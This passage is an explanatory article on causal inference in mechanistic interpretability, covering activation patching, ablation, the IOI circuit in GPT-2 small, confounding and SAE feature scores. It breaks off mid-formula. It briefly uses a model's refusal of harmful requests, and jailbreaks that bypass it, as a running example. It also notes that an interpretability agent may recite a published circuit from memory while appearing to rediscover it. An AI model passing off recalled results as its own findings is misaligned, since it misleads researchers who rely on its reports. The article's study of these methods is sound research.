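# Hidden confounders and shared upstream causes in causal claims about neural circuits

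## How circuit claims are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Its explanations often take the form of a circuit, a set of internal components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers change one part of the network and see what happens to the output. They can do this because they can read every number the network computes and overwrite any of them mid-run. Whether the changed part is responsible for the behaviour is a question of causal inference. A similar problem arises in statistics, where a confounder (a common cause of two quantities) can make one quantity look like the effect of the other.

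### Components and the residual stream

Most circuit work on language concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

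*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a transformer's computation in terms that circuit researchers still use. Every token position has a running sum, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the sum at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

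An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the stream. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including it. The match between the query and each key determines how strongly the head attends to that position. The head uses a different matrix to compute the value it copies from each position. An experimenter can therefore interfere with either where a head attends or what it copies from there, without changing the other.

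Each component's output is a separate term in a sum, so an experimenter can easily replace one term with another. But every later component takes that sum as input, so changing one term can affect all of them, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### Activation patching

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find the components that determine which name the model outputs, an experimenter using activation patching first writes a second prompt with a different correct answer, for instance by changing the second "John" to "Mary".

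1. Run the model on the original prompt (the clean run) and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the altered prompt (the corrupted run) and record the logits.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes.
4. Compare the result with the corrupted run, then move on to the next component.

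The usual readout is the logit difference: the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a common scale:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A component that restores nothing scores 0 and one that restores the whole preference scores 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than probability or accuracy, partly because a component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't affect it. They also note that, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, a patch that only damages the model and weakens its preferences will look like a partial restoration. If the clean difference is +3.5 and the corrupted one is −3.5, a patch that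 removes the preference altogether scores 0.5.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both of the Mary-and-John prompts call for a name, so patching misses the components that signal that a name comes next. If the second prompt used three unrelated names, the experiment would also find components that detect a repeated name. The choice of second prompt is therefore part of the claim, though researchers do not always present it that way.

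The four steps above describe denoising, in which the experimenter puts a clean value into a corrupted run. In noising, the experimenter puts a corrupted value into a clean run and looks for what breaks. The common interpretation is that denoising finds components sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising finds components necessary to maintain it. Current software uses the same labels, for example *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing the reward models that score other models' answers.

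Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why noising and denoising can give different results. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, so noising identifies both, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is sufficient, denoising identifies both, but noising only one has no effect because the other is enough to produce the behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same discrepancy algebraically for a simplified model. Patching a component shifts the decision score by β(a′ − a), where β is the component's weight, a its value on the current prompt and a′ its value on the donor prompt, whereas the effect of ablation depends on βa. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

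Calling a component "sufficient" also overstates what denoising shows. A clean value from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean computation before it, so patching it in can restore the answer while every earlier component remains corrupted. This doesn't mean that the late component produces the answer by itself.

### Ablation, edges and paths

Ablation removes a component's signal without necessarily aiming at a particular alternative answer. Its variants differ in what goes into the gap:

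- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, which makes it a form of noising.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on its average output as a kind of constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of reference set determines what counts as signal. The argument for resampling is that it gives the component a value it produces on some input, although the combination with the rest of the network may still be new. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three methods on one scale, where a component's normal value is +1 and its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer is −1. Zero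 and mean ablation land at points that vary from prompt to prompt, so two studies that both "ablated the head" may have changed its output by quite different amounts.

All these edits affect everything downstream of the component, whereas an edge knockout removes only the signal that one component sends to another. Path patching replaces that signal with its value from a different prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the experimenter first records all activations on both prompts. The experimenter then reruns the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original output, while the MLPs recompute. Only the input that would reach the chosen receiver is saved. Finally, the experimenter runs the original prompt again with that saved input at the receiver and lets everything after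 it recompute. The change in logit difference is the measured effect of the path.

### Probes and SAE features

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. However, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that probing studies often did not run causal tests of whether the network uses this information.

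A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called SAE features. Researchers can patch or ablate a feature much as they would an attention head, but the SAE learns its features only from regularities in the activations, without any intervention on the model.

### The IOI circuit

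The Mary-and-John sentence comes from the best-known circuit study of a language model. Wang and colleagues, at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model sees two names, one of which is repeated as the subject of the last clause, and must predict the other. Across 100,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

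Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the S in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, "John".

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
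| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that mark to produce the same repetition signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, pass the signal on and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name |
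| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching from each head directly to the logits, they found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference and two whose replacement raised it. To find out what the first three do, they measured where those heads attend (on average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the correct name) and then tested copying directly. They took the residual stream at a name's position, after the first MLP, and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices and by the unembedding. For the three heads, called Name Movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. The copying test is independent of the patching, which is a good part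 of why the Name Mover label is among the better supported ones in the circuit.

They then looked for the heads that influence the Name Movers' queries, found the four S-Inhibition Heads, and repeated the search for the heads that feed into those. They also separated two signals an S-Inhibition Head might pass on, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Patching in outputs from prompts with the position reversed and the name unchanged lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Randomizing the name and keeping the position lowered it only to 2.45, so position evidently matters more.

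To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and left the MLPs alone. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. In this test, which they call faithfulness, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller version with 13 heads, without the Negative and Backup groups, did no worse, so faithfulness is weak evidence that the list of heads is right. A second test, minimality, requires each head to matter in at least one reduced version of the circuit. Every head passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original difference.

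Completeness, the hardest of the three tests, requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced small discrepancies. But a greedy search for bad cases found subsets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by its discoverers' standard.

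The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is still the field's reference case. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI as one of the most studied tasks and uses the published heads as a baseline. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) patched all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads in GPT-2 small on the same task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the language model GPT-5 recites the head groups with their indices and credits the work to Anthropic, so an interpretability agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may be recalling it from its training data.

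Agreement with the published circuit also depends on how the patching is set up. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, across all token positions, and detected at most one of the three Name Movers, whichever corruption and metric they used. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports patching head outputs at the final position only and recovering all three. Like Wang and colleagues, it finds that head 10.7 has a strong negative effect, but it calls the head a backup head, while they class it as a Negative Name Mover. The different label may be a slip, but the patching score alone would not settle which function the head has.

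### From an effect to a function

A patching experiment measures how much the logit difference changes on specific prompts, with a specific replacement value and the rest of the network in a specific state. The claim "This head moves the name to the output" is far broader, because it covers prompts that nobody ran and attributes a function to the head.

Wang and colleagues showed where the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads attend. They also showed that patching those heads with activations from prompts with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. They acknowledged that, for lack of time, they had not checked the weights to test whether the Duplicate Token Heads detect a match and copy a position. They also did not investigate how the Induction Heads come to supply a position signal, which differs from the role earlier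 work had given such heads.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, raise the problem for a single number. Suppose that patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Readers of a circuit diagram may reuse that figure, but patching one head at a time generally cannot show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if a head upstream of it changed. The 0.5 may partly reflect a signal the head shares with its neighbours, or backup heads that made up for part of the loss. The replacement value may also have carried more information than the experimenter meant to change, or put the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The change in the output does not distinguish between these cases.

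## What confounding means inside a network

When a head shares a signal with its neighbours, its correlation with the output may be due entirely to them. Statisticians call this confounding, and three equations are enough to show it. A signal U in the prompt is +1 or −1, equally often. Components A and B both copy it, and the output Y depends on B alone:

A = U,  B = U,  Y = 2B

As a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this is A ← U → B → Y.

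A researcher who only records activations finds that Y is 2 whenever A is +1 and −2 whenever A is −1, so regressing Y on A gives a slope of 2. If the researcher sets A directly, Y does not change, because no later part of the network uses A. U is the confounder because it causes both A and Y, which makes them vary together.

### The exact definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two results apart. E(Y | A = 1) is the average of Y over the prompts on which A happens to be 1. E(Y | do(A = 1)) is the average after an experimenter has replaced the equation A = U with A = 1 and left every other equation alone. In the example:

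E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = −1) = 2 − (−2) = 4

E(Y | do(A = 1)) − E(Y | do(A = −1)) = 0 − 0 = 0

The difference of 4 corresponds to a change of 2 in A, hence the slope of 2.

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, write Yₐ for the value Y would take if someone set A to a. There is no confounding, given a set S of other variables, if Yₐ is statistically independent of A among cases that share the same S. In the example, Yₐ equals 2U whatever a is, and A equals U, so Yₐ and A are perfectly correlated. Among prompts with the same U, Yₐ is constant, so there is no confounding. VanderWeele and Shpitser define a confounder as a member of some minimally sufficient set, meaning a set that removes the confounding but would no longer do so if any member were left out. The set can't include consequences of A. Strictly, B is also a confounder, since holding B fixed also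 makes Yₐ constant. But B is the component that produces Y, and people who worry about a hidden confounder usually mean a common cause like U.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, and identification means showing that the available evidence, under stated assumptions, fixes its value. Here the estimand is the change in Y when someone sets A to a different value. Recordings alone do not identify it, because a second network with Y = 2A would produce the same recordings, even though its effect is 2 per unit instead of 0. The usual statistical remedy, comparing prompts with the same U, also fails because A never varies among them. A single experiment that sets A to a different value distinguishes the two networks.

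These ideas carry over directly to a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, treats a network together with a distribution of prompts as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes. The activations are the variables, the layers supply the functions, and only the prompt comes from outside. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) noted that the input is an ancestor of every activation. Any two activations that respond to the prompt therefore have a common cause, so a correlation between them is unsurprising.

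### The argument that patching cannot be confounded

Setting A by hand gave the right answer immediately, which suggests that researchers who patch and ablate have nothing to worry about:

1. Setting a variable cuts it off from its causes.
2. Researchers can set every activation in a network.
3. Patching results are therefore free of confounding.

Parts of this argument appear throughout the literature. Vig and colleagues wrote that they could produce a model's output under any conceivable intervention on the same input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrasted networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and manipulate perfectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that probing finds correlations while patching lets researchers "make definitive causal claims".

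A hard intervention, as Geiger and colleagues define it, replaces a variable's function with a constant, so its old causes no longer influence it. But an edit may set more than the variable the researcher names. Suppose A and B are two numbers in the output of the same head, and a researcher who has noticed only A patches the whole output from a prompt with U = −1 into one with U = +1. Y falls from 2 to −2, and the researcher credits A with an effect of 2 per unit, the same wrong figure the regression gave. The patch cut the head off from the current prompt, but U had already set A and B together in the donor prompt, and the patched output kept that correlation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists patching correlated variables together among the method's main risks.

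Researchers can set every activation in a network, but the variable of interest is often a concept, such as "the name that occurs twice" or "this request is harmful", and someone has to propose where the network represents it. Geiger and colleagues concede that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a model, in the sense that its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. The open question is whether a simpler description in human terms is faithful to those facts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example of how such a description can fail in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns variables from those changes cannot separate the two. A researcher who then sets the learned variable and calls it "sentiment" is changing a mixture of sentiment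 and topic, however precise the intervention is.

Finally, researchers often want to claim something other than the effect of an edit, such as that a signal travels from head A to head B to the output. Measuring the two steps separately is not enough to support this claim, as Mueller (2024) shows in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have lived anyway. Similarly, patching might show that A changes B and that B changes the output, but it would not follow that changing A changes the output. Mueller expects that dependence in networks will generally fail to carry across both steps unless everything A contributes has to pass through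 B. An entire residual stream can be such a bottleneck, but there is no reason to expect a single head or neuron to be one.

Claims about a component's natural function also go beyond what the edit shows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the effect measured by patching has one definite value, because the experimenter has fully specified both the model and the intervention. But it argues that a large effect doesn't identify a component as the locus of the mechanism, since several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour. Inferring the mechanism from the effect requires further assumptions, such as that the circuit includes every causal pathway. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) finds papers that leave such assumptions unstated.

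Only some of these failures are confounding in the strict sense. When an edit also carries a second signal, or one label covers two things that always vary together, a common cause leads to the wrong attribution. A claim about a path or a natural function goes wrong instead because the experiment measured a different estimand from the one the claim is about.

### What the experiment does establish

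For a prompt x and a replacement value a′, the effect of an edit is a subtraction:

effect(x) = Y(x, do(A = a′)) − Y(x)

Both terms come from running the network. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, there is no extra randomness inside it, so the same prompt with the same edit always gives the same activations and output. Subtracting the terms therefore gives the effect of that exact edit on each tested prompt, however many unsuspected causes A shares with other components.

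A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, so even a well-run randomised trial yields averages over groups. Vig and colleagues noted that this problem disappears for a model, because they can run the same sentence through it with and without an intervention.

The guarantee covers the whole edit, including any part the researcher did not intend, but only on the tested prompts. An average over 500 prompts is exact for those 500, but extending it to other prompts is ordinary statistical inference, which requires an argument about how the researcher chose the 500.

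### Problems that resemble confounding

Researchers sometimes call any misleading result "confounded". Several problems besides confounding can make a patching result misleading, and they need different remedies.

Mediation is the easiest to mix up with confounding, because it also involves a third variable. A mediator is on the causal path from cause to effect, whereas a confounder influences both. In an example from Vig and colleagues, the model gives "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she" after the prompt "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. A neuron that carries part of this change is a mediator. To measure its share, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Adjusting for the neuron as though it were a confounder would remove part of the effect they want to explain.

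In medicine, splitting an effect this way requires assuming that no hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) meets this condition by design, using a network in which every path from input to prediction runs through one layer of concepts. By contrast, information can reach the output without passing through an ordinary attention head.

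An interaction doesn't require a common cause. If Y = A × B, raising A from −1 to +1 raises Y by 2 when B is +1 and lowers it by 2 when B is −1. Both measurements are correct, but each holds only for that value of B. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) find that activation patching estimates include interaction terms of this kind as well as the component's own effect. They report that in the IOI circuit these terms make some components invisible and inflate the apparent importance of others.

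With compensation, a component can produce the whole output and still have a measured effect of 0. Let A = U, B = U − A and Y = A + B. On an ordinary run, B is 0 and A supplies all of Y. If a researcher sets A to 0, B becomes U and Y doesn't change. In the confounded network, a measured effect of 0 correctly showed that A was idle. The 0 is just as accurate here, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that A is idle.

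The choice of prompts can create a correlation between components that have no common cause. Suppose components A and B are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them is +1. A researcher who keeps only the correctly answered prompts discards those where both are −1. Among the remaining prompts, B is always +1 when A is −1, but only half the time when A is +1. VanderWeele and Shpitser use a related structure to reject the older definition of a confounder as any variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. Adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias where there was none.

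More than one circuit can still fit the results even when every measurement is accurate and unbiased. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if either of them is. Ablating either A or B to zero leaves Y correct on every input, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} pass a faithfulness test equally well. In a case this small, further experiments can distinguish them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes Y to 1, which would not happen if {B} were the whole circuit. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way.

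### The ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes over interpretability results come from claims that need stronger evidence than the method provides. They sort claims and evidence by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung, association, concerns whether A and B vary together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

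Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a probe can predict refusal from one layer's activations. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but it doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both these activations and the refusal. This is the three-equation network again, with the other concept as U, the layer's activations as A and refusal as Y.

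Overwriting the layer's activations separates the two possibilities. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher can say that intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues do not take this as proof that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals). The counterfactual version starts from one successful jailbreak and seeks the change in activations that would have made the model refuse in that case.

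They also hold that ordinary patching does not reach the counterfactual rung. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in".

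This objection seems too strict for a question about activations. The researcher has the background conditions, which are the prompt and the weights, and the network itself is the model that determines how everything else responds. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation at layer 5 gives the answer. The objection is stronger when the variable is a concept, or when the question doesn't specify what stays fixed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which studies how neurons influence one another within a network's normal operation, carries out Pearl's three steps by changing the input and propagating it through the unchanged network. Suppose U = +1 in the three-equation network, and the question is what Y would have been if A had been −1. Overwriting A leaves Y at 2. Changing the input until A is −1 also changes B, and Y becomes −2. Both answers are correct for the change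 they describe, but only overwriting isolates the effect of A.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of published claims goes beyond what the method supports. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 186 claims from 50 papers, and 53.5% of those with a valid score allowed a reading on a higher rung than the method supported. A typical case was a patching result reported with wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Seven language models, including Opus, then rated the same claims and agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The result also depends on a coding rule that treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims whose gap rested solely on conventional wording, the share fell to 47.0%.

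## Common causes behind correlations, probes and feature scores

An SAE can split one layer's activations into tens of thousands of features, so researchers rarely begin by ablating each one. They often record activations on ordinary prompts and pick the features that correlate most strongly with the behaviour. This step involves no intervention, so a shared cause can mislead researchers just as it can in medicine or economics.

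Text is often a shared cause of correlations between features, because concepts that appear together tend to activate their features together. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, includes correlated features for this reason. It also includes hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", is active. If a model used only the "dog" feature to produce some answer, the "golden retriever" feature would still correlate with that answer.

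### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that two features, A and B, both respond to a signal U in the prompt, and that the output Y depends on both:

A = U,  B = 0.9U + noise,  Y = 0.5A + 2B

On recorded prompts, B therefore equals 0.9A + noise. A researcher who records A and Y but overlooks B is in effect fitting

Y = 0.5A + 2(0.9A + noise) = 2.3A + 2 × noise

and finds a slope of 2.3. But if the researcher raises A by 1 and leaves everything else alone, B stays where it was and Y rises by only 0.5. The other 1.8 is omitted-variable bias. The general formula is

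fitted slope on A = effect of A + (effect of B) × (slope of B on A)

where the slope of B on A is their covariance divided by the variance of A. The bias disappears if B has no effect on the output or doesn't vary with A. It can also reverse the sign: with Y = 0.5A − 2B, the fitted slope is −1.3, although raising A still raises Y.

If A caused B, the recordings would look the same, but B would be a mediator and 2.3 would be the right answer.

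Adding B to the regression gives the right answers, 0.5 and 2, as long as the noise makes B vary separately from A. The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), measures how much the overlap increases the variance of the estimated slope on A, where R² is the share of A's variance that the other variables predict. If U has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.19, R² is 0.81 and the slope's variance is about five times what it would be without the overlap.

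Adjustment also requires the right variables. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for estimating causal effects from data, includes tests on small artificial causal graphs. Regression removed the false effect when a measured common cause had produced the correlation, but it failed when the feature was a consequence of the outcome Y. A similar problem can arise in studies of refusal if a researcher averages activations over the model's whole response, because a feature that fires on "I'm sorry" may be a consequence of the refusal.

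### What recordings leave open

The most direct study of this problem in language models comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Their estimand, which they call intervention attribution, is the first-order effect of a specified edit on the output. The gradient gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate of the activation, so the attribution is

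α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

One backward pass per prompt, the same computation that training uses, supplies the gradient.

They prove that recordings generally do not determine this number. For example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (x₁, x₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the outputs 0 and 1. A network that computes x₁ fits these data, and so does one that computes x₁ + 5x₂, because x₂ is 0 on both prompts. Adding 1 to x₂ has no effect in the first network but raises the output by 5 in the second. The 5 could be any other number, and every correlation, difference in means and probe weight would still be the same.

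In general, the recordings cover only the directions in which the observed activations differ. If any part of the average edit lies outside the span of those differences, the recordings are compatible with every value of the attribution, positive or negative. Part of the average edit nearly always lay outside that span in Guo and colleagues' data. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and token length, which left at most 11 prompts per group and therefore at most ten dimensions of variation. A model's activation has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at every token position. For a typical steering edit, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, more than 99.9% of the edit's length was outside the observed span.

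That figure is partly due to the small groups. More prompts would cover more directions, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that these directions would stay uncovered across all natural text. The proof also concerns someone who has only the recordings. A researcher with the weights can find the effect by computing the gradient, but an observational score is not a suitable way to measure it.

### Three ways a probe's prediction goes wrong

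A correlation ranks features without predicting how much an edit will change the output. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the feature's activation, and multiply its slope by the average edit. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and show that its distance from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

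The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe fits one straight line across prompts, and the slope of that line can differ from the network's average sensitivity at those prompts. For example, suppose x is −1 or 1, equally often, and the output is x³. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. For an edit of +1, the probe implies a change of 1 and the attribution is 3, so the residual is 1 − 3 = −2. The residual is zero when the output is linear in the activations, and also when the activations follow a non-degenerate normal distribution.

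The omitted-variable term is the bias from the worked example, where it accounts for the whole gap of 1.8 between ρ (2.3) and α (0.5). It also covers edits at token positions the probe leaves out. If a probe uses only the last token and a feature fires only on earlier ones, the probe implies that ablating the feature will change nothing.

When a feature is ablated, its average attribution also includes the covariance between the edit and the gradient, because ablation removes a lot where the feature fires strongly and nothing where it is silent. Suppose x is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is x²/4. The fitted slope is 1/2 and the average edit is −1, so the probe-based estimate of the change is −1/2. But the attribution, which averages the edit times the gradient, is −1, because the network is sensitive to x only on the prompts where x is 2, and those are also the only prompts that ablation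 changes.

In this last example, the probe correctly predicts the ablation's effect. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, for an average change of −1/2. The attribution extrapolates from the effect of a tiny edit, so it can be less accurate than the probe for a large edit when the function is curved. The theorem explains why ρ and α differ, but only experiments can show which better predicts a real ablation.

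### Predictions against real edits

Guo and colleagues ran these experiments on four models, each with an SAE at one layer, and on eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms, subtraction and IOI. They chose candidate features with FDFI, which scores a feature's importance from recordings while accounting for its correlation with other features.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (steering, median) | Ablation sign right, gradient | Ablation sign right, probe |
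|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe coefficients were thus typically 20 to 35 times too large as estimates of the steering attribution. The median omitted-variable term was 41–59% of the coefficient's size, depending on the model, and the median Stein residual was 58–92%, so curvature contributed at least as much to the error as confounding did. Features also overlapped far more than in the worked example. The median variance inflation factor was between 78 and 142, so other directions in the activation predicted about 99% of the variation in a typical feature's score.

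Coefficients estimated from small groups of prompts are noisy, and this noise alone could produce a gap between coefficient and attribution. Guo and colleagues simulated the noise with the two set equal, and in all 20,000 runs the median ratio was closer to 1 than the median they observed. The evidence is weaker for individual features, where they found a significant gap in 227 of 756 feature-task pairs.

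In steering experiments with very small steps, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect for all 380 features tested. Calculus nearly guarantees this, and the edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so larger steps are a better test. With a step as large as the feature's maximum activation, the attribution still had the right sign for about 95% or more of the FDFI candidates. At five times that size, it was off by more than half its own value for most of them.

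The probe's 17–35% in the table's ablation results is below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a miss. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there. It does not systematically predict the wrong direction. When they averaged over all positions instead, these no-change predictions almost disappeared, but the attribution was still typically only 6–30% of the change the probe implied. The 91–97% for gradients covers only ablations that had some effect, and it measures whether the predicted direction was right, not the size. On the two Gemma models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.6.

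In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't add evidence for it.

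### Graphs of features that fire together

Some studies use correlations to map whole circuits. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) connected two SAE features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

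Sparse features pass this threshold easily. If two features fire only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whether one drives the other or both respond separately to the word.

Deng and colleagues tested the modules by intervening on them. Ablating a China module on a question about China's capital replaced "Beijing" with other capitals, led by Madrid. When they ablated the China module and amplified a Nigeria module on a question about China's language, the model answered "English". Across the country questions, swapping one country for another succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 83% when they edited only the single most influential feature. Verb swaps, in tasks such as forming the past tense, succeeded 48% of the time. Ablating the country modules left accuracy on other tasks at 93% or higher, but ablating the verb modules lowered it to 73% on country facts and 64%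 on translation.

These tests are good evidence that the country modules affect the answers, but weaker evidence for the graph. The comparison with a single feature does not separate the benefit of co-activation from the benefit of editing more features. Deng and colleagues also chose the country modules partly by which ablations changed the answer in the expected way, although they ran the swaps on differently worded prompts. Finally, ablating a whole module does not test its edges. To test an edge, a researcher would have to ablate a feature in one layer and check whether the activation of its neighbour in the next layer falls.

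A co-activation graph can also support a more modest claim. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links features according to how consistently one is active when another is. If an edge from "dog" to "animal" means only that the "animal" feature is active whenever the "dog" feature is, recorded activations are enough to establish it.

### The part an SAE leaves out

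Even a complete list of features omits something, because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

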